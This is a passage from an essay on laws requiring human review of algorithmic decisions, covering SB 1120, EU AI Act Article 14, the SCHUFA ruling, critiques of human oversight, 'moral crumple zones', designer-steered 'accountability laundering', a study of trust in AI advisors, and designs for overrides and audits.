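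The law sets no minimum time for the review. ProPublica reported in 2023, from internal company documents, that doctors at the insurer Cigna had approved over 300,000 denials in two months after a program flagged the claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. A review that short could hardly meet SB 1120's standard, because nobody can consider a patient's history in a second. But regulators would find it much harder to catch a doctor who opens every file and always agrees with the software.

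### The case for requiring a person

Defenders of these laws argue first that someone must be accountable. A court can question a loan officer or a doctor under oath, and an employer or a licensing board can discipline them, but an algorithm can't be held to account in these ways. If no person made the decision, the bank may blame the software company, which may in turn blame the data.

They also argue that people must be able to contest decisions that affect them. An applicant may know that an unpaid debt on their record belongs to someone else with the same name. A person who hears this can correct the decision, whereas an algorithm that uses only recorded data would repeat the error.

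A person can also refuse to carry out an objective that the designer should not have chosen. Doctors could at least ignore the alert that an opioid maker had paid for, and leasing agents who sympathized with their tenants could reject a rent increase. They could not have done so if the software had written the prescriptions and set the rents itself. This argument holds even if people are less accurate than the algorithm on average, because accuracy is no benefit when the algorithm is designed for the wrong objective.

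### Whether people can do the job

The policy scholar Ben Green examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found two faults. First, people often cannot perform the oversight assigned to them. They follow bad recommendations and override good ones, and explanations and training do not reliably help. Second, the policies make flawed algorithms look safe, so an agency can adopt a tool it could not otherwise defend and then blame the employee who was supposed to catch its mistakes. In the IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, the economist Johannes Walter similarly complains that too many people see human oversight "as a panacea".

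Green does not conclude that algorithms should decide alone. He wants agencies to show that an algorithm suits the decision and that evidence supports the human oversight they propose. The public or its representatives would then review this justification before the agency could use the algorithm. If the algorithm is safe only with oversight that people cannot provide, the agency should not use it.

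The field evidence supports Green's first claim in some places but not in others. Overrides made results worse for most of the mid-Atlantic bail judges, while Allegheny County's call screeners, who had more information of their own, followed faulty scores less often. A law that requires oversight everywhere does not account for this difference. Such a law can also lower the quality of decisions when the person reasons perfectly but has different aims, as in Xu's model of child protection.

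Another reply is that there are reasons to involve a person besides catching errors. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list several, such as giving reasons, treating those affected with dignity and slowing a process down. They argue that lawmakers should say which role they want the person to play, since someone well placed for one role may be badly placed for another. This is a good defence of some laws, but not of laws that rely on the person to catch errors.

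Green's criticism also applies more strongly to Article 14 than to the GDPR's right to contest a decision. An overseer under Article 14 may have little information that the algorithm has not already used. An employee who reviews a complaint hears from the applicant, who often knows something that is missing from the data. But people have to invoke this right themselves, and many never learn that there was anything to contest.

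### Who takes the blame for a steered decision

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes how a person with formal responsibility but little control can take the blame when an automated system fails. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors and the autopilot switched off, leaving the pilots to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised. Much of the public discussion concerned the pilots' errors, though years of automation had given them little chance to keep up the skills they needed.

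This outcome can arise without anyone intending it, whereas the "accountability laundering" that Xu and Dean describe is deliberate, because the designer steers the decision and leaves the decision-maker to answer for it. Suppose a bank that wants more lending has its algorithm report 0.9 for applicants whose true chance of repaying is 0.7. An officer with a threshold of 0.75 approves 100 of them, expecting about 10 defaults, but 30 default. In any one case, the file shows only that the officer approved a bad loan. Comparing all 100 reported figures with the repayments would reveal the inflation, but the bank holds the files needed to do this.

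Xu and Dean suggest that their results on the limits of control show how much to worry about a designer steering an officer's decisions. According to those results, the danger is greatest when the officer suspects nothing and the designer wants decisions that the officer would find plausible. Article 14 offers little protection here. It requires that overseers be able to understand the system's capacities and limitations, but it does not mention whose interests the recommendations serve.

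The SCHUFA ruling comes closer to addressing the problem because the CJEU treated the score as the decision. This placed legal duties on the company that produced the score, even though a bank had formally made the choice. SB 1120 instead assigns the decision to the clinician. This gives patients someone to question, but the clinician could also take the blame for bad decisions if the insurer sets a pace that leaves no time for proper review.

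### What people want from an AI advisor

People seem more willing to take advice from an AI than to let it act for them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, asked 121 people in the US and the UK to compare three AI advisors on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday party or prepare for work. Participants then considered using the same advisors for new tasks, and could choose one of the three or none.

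Participants rejected all three advisors in 12% of choices about whom to consult, 27% about who could draft a message for them to review, and 38% about who could act on their behalf. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both questions concerned the same six tasks, while the drafting question used different situations.

Some of the tasks, such as screening job candidates and moderating an online forum, involved decisions that would affect other people. Participants refused to let an advisor act in 40% of choices about tasks like these and 37% of choices about their own communications, so the effect on others made little difference. In most choices, they accepted one of the advisors even when it would act. However, all the tasks were hypothetical and participants imagined themselves as the AI's users, so the study doesn't show how people would feel about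 an AI that decided on their own loan or bail.

Park and colleagues built the advisors from each participant's answers to a questionnaire about values. When participants chose whom to ask for advice, their most common choice, at 40%, was an advisor that argued from their values but recommended the opposite of what those values seemed to favour. This suggests that people may welcome disagreement from an advisor that shares their concerns, which is encouraging for a designer who wants to correct biases openly. But the researchers inferred the favoured decision from the questionnaire and did not ask participants what they would do, so some of the advice that looked like disagreement may have matched the participant's own choice.

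### Designing the override

A law can give someone the power to override a recommendation without specifying how to use that power. The simplest design is to require a reason for each override. Reasons can reveal information that only the decision-maker has, but a demanding process like the one RealPage allegedly used can also discourage people from overriding. To avoid favoring either choice, an agency could ask for reasons in a random tenth of all cases, whether or not the person followed the recommendation. Someone with no stake in the recommendations should read the answers.

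An audit can compare overrides with later outcomes, but only for approved loans, because a bank never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid (the selective labels problem). A loan officer who expects such an audit has a reason to refuse more people, because the audit can't detect a wrongful refusal. To reduce this problem, the auditor could have a second officer decide a random sample of the same files without seeing the recommendation or the first decision. Audits also need many cases from each decision-maker to separate skill from luck.

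Organisations can also limit which cases a person may override. This makes sense where the person's private information could rarely change the right decision, but it conflicts with Article 14, which calls for a person to be able to override the system in any particular situation. A limit in one direction would fit the law better. For example, a clinician could approve care against the software's recommendation at any time, but would need a second signature to deny care that the software had recommended approving. This rule would protect patients from an insurer that gains from denials. It would also lower the threshold for approval, so more disputed requests would succeed, including some for useless procedures. Lawmakers should defend that choice openly rather than present it as a correction of errors.

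The last design has the person record a judgment before seeing the advice. In the SCHUFA example, this can show how much the score influences refusals, which the refusal rate alone could not. If officers refuse 95 of the 100 low-scoring applicants after seeing the score but would have refused 93 on their own, the score changes few decisions. If they would have refused only 60, it plays a large part in the outcome. The first judgment also preserves what the person knew or believed before the algorithm could influence it.

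Recording a first judgment takes time, and people may stick to an answer once they have committed to it. An organisation could limit both problems by recording first judgments in only a random sample of cases. If it also stored the algorithm's original estimate and the figure shown on screen, an auditor could see whether someone had adjusted the advice and how far the advice moved the decision.

The AI Act does not specifically require any of these designs. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the Act's technical standards draw on research into automation bias and how people work with AI. Those standards are late, so their drafters still have time to ask providers for evidence that overseers can tell good recommendations from bad ones.
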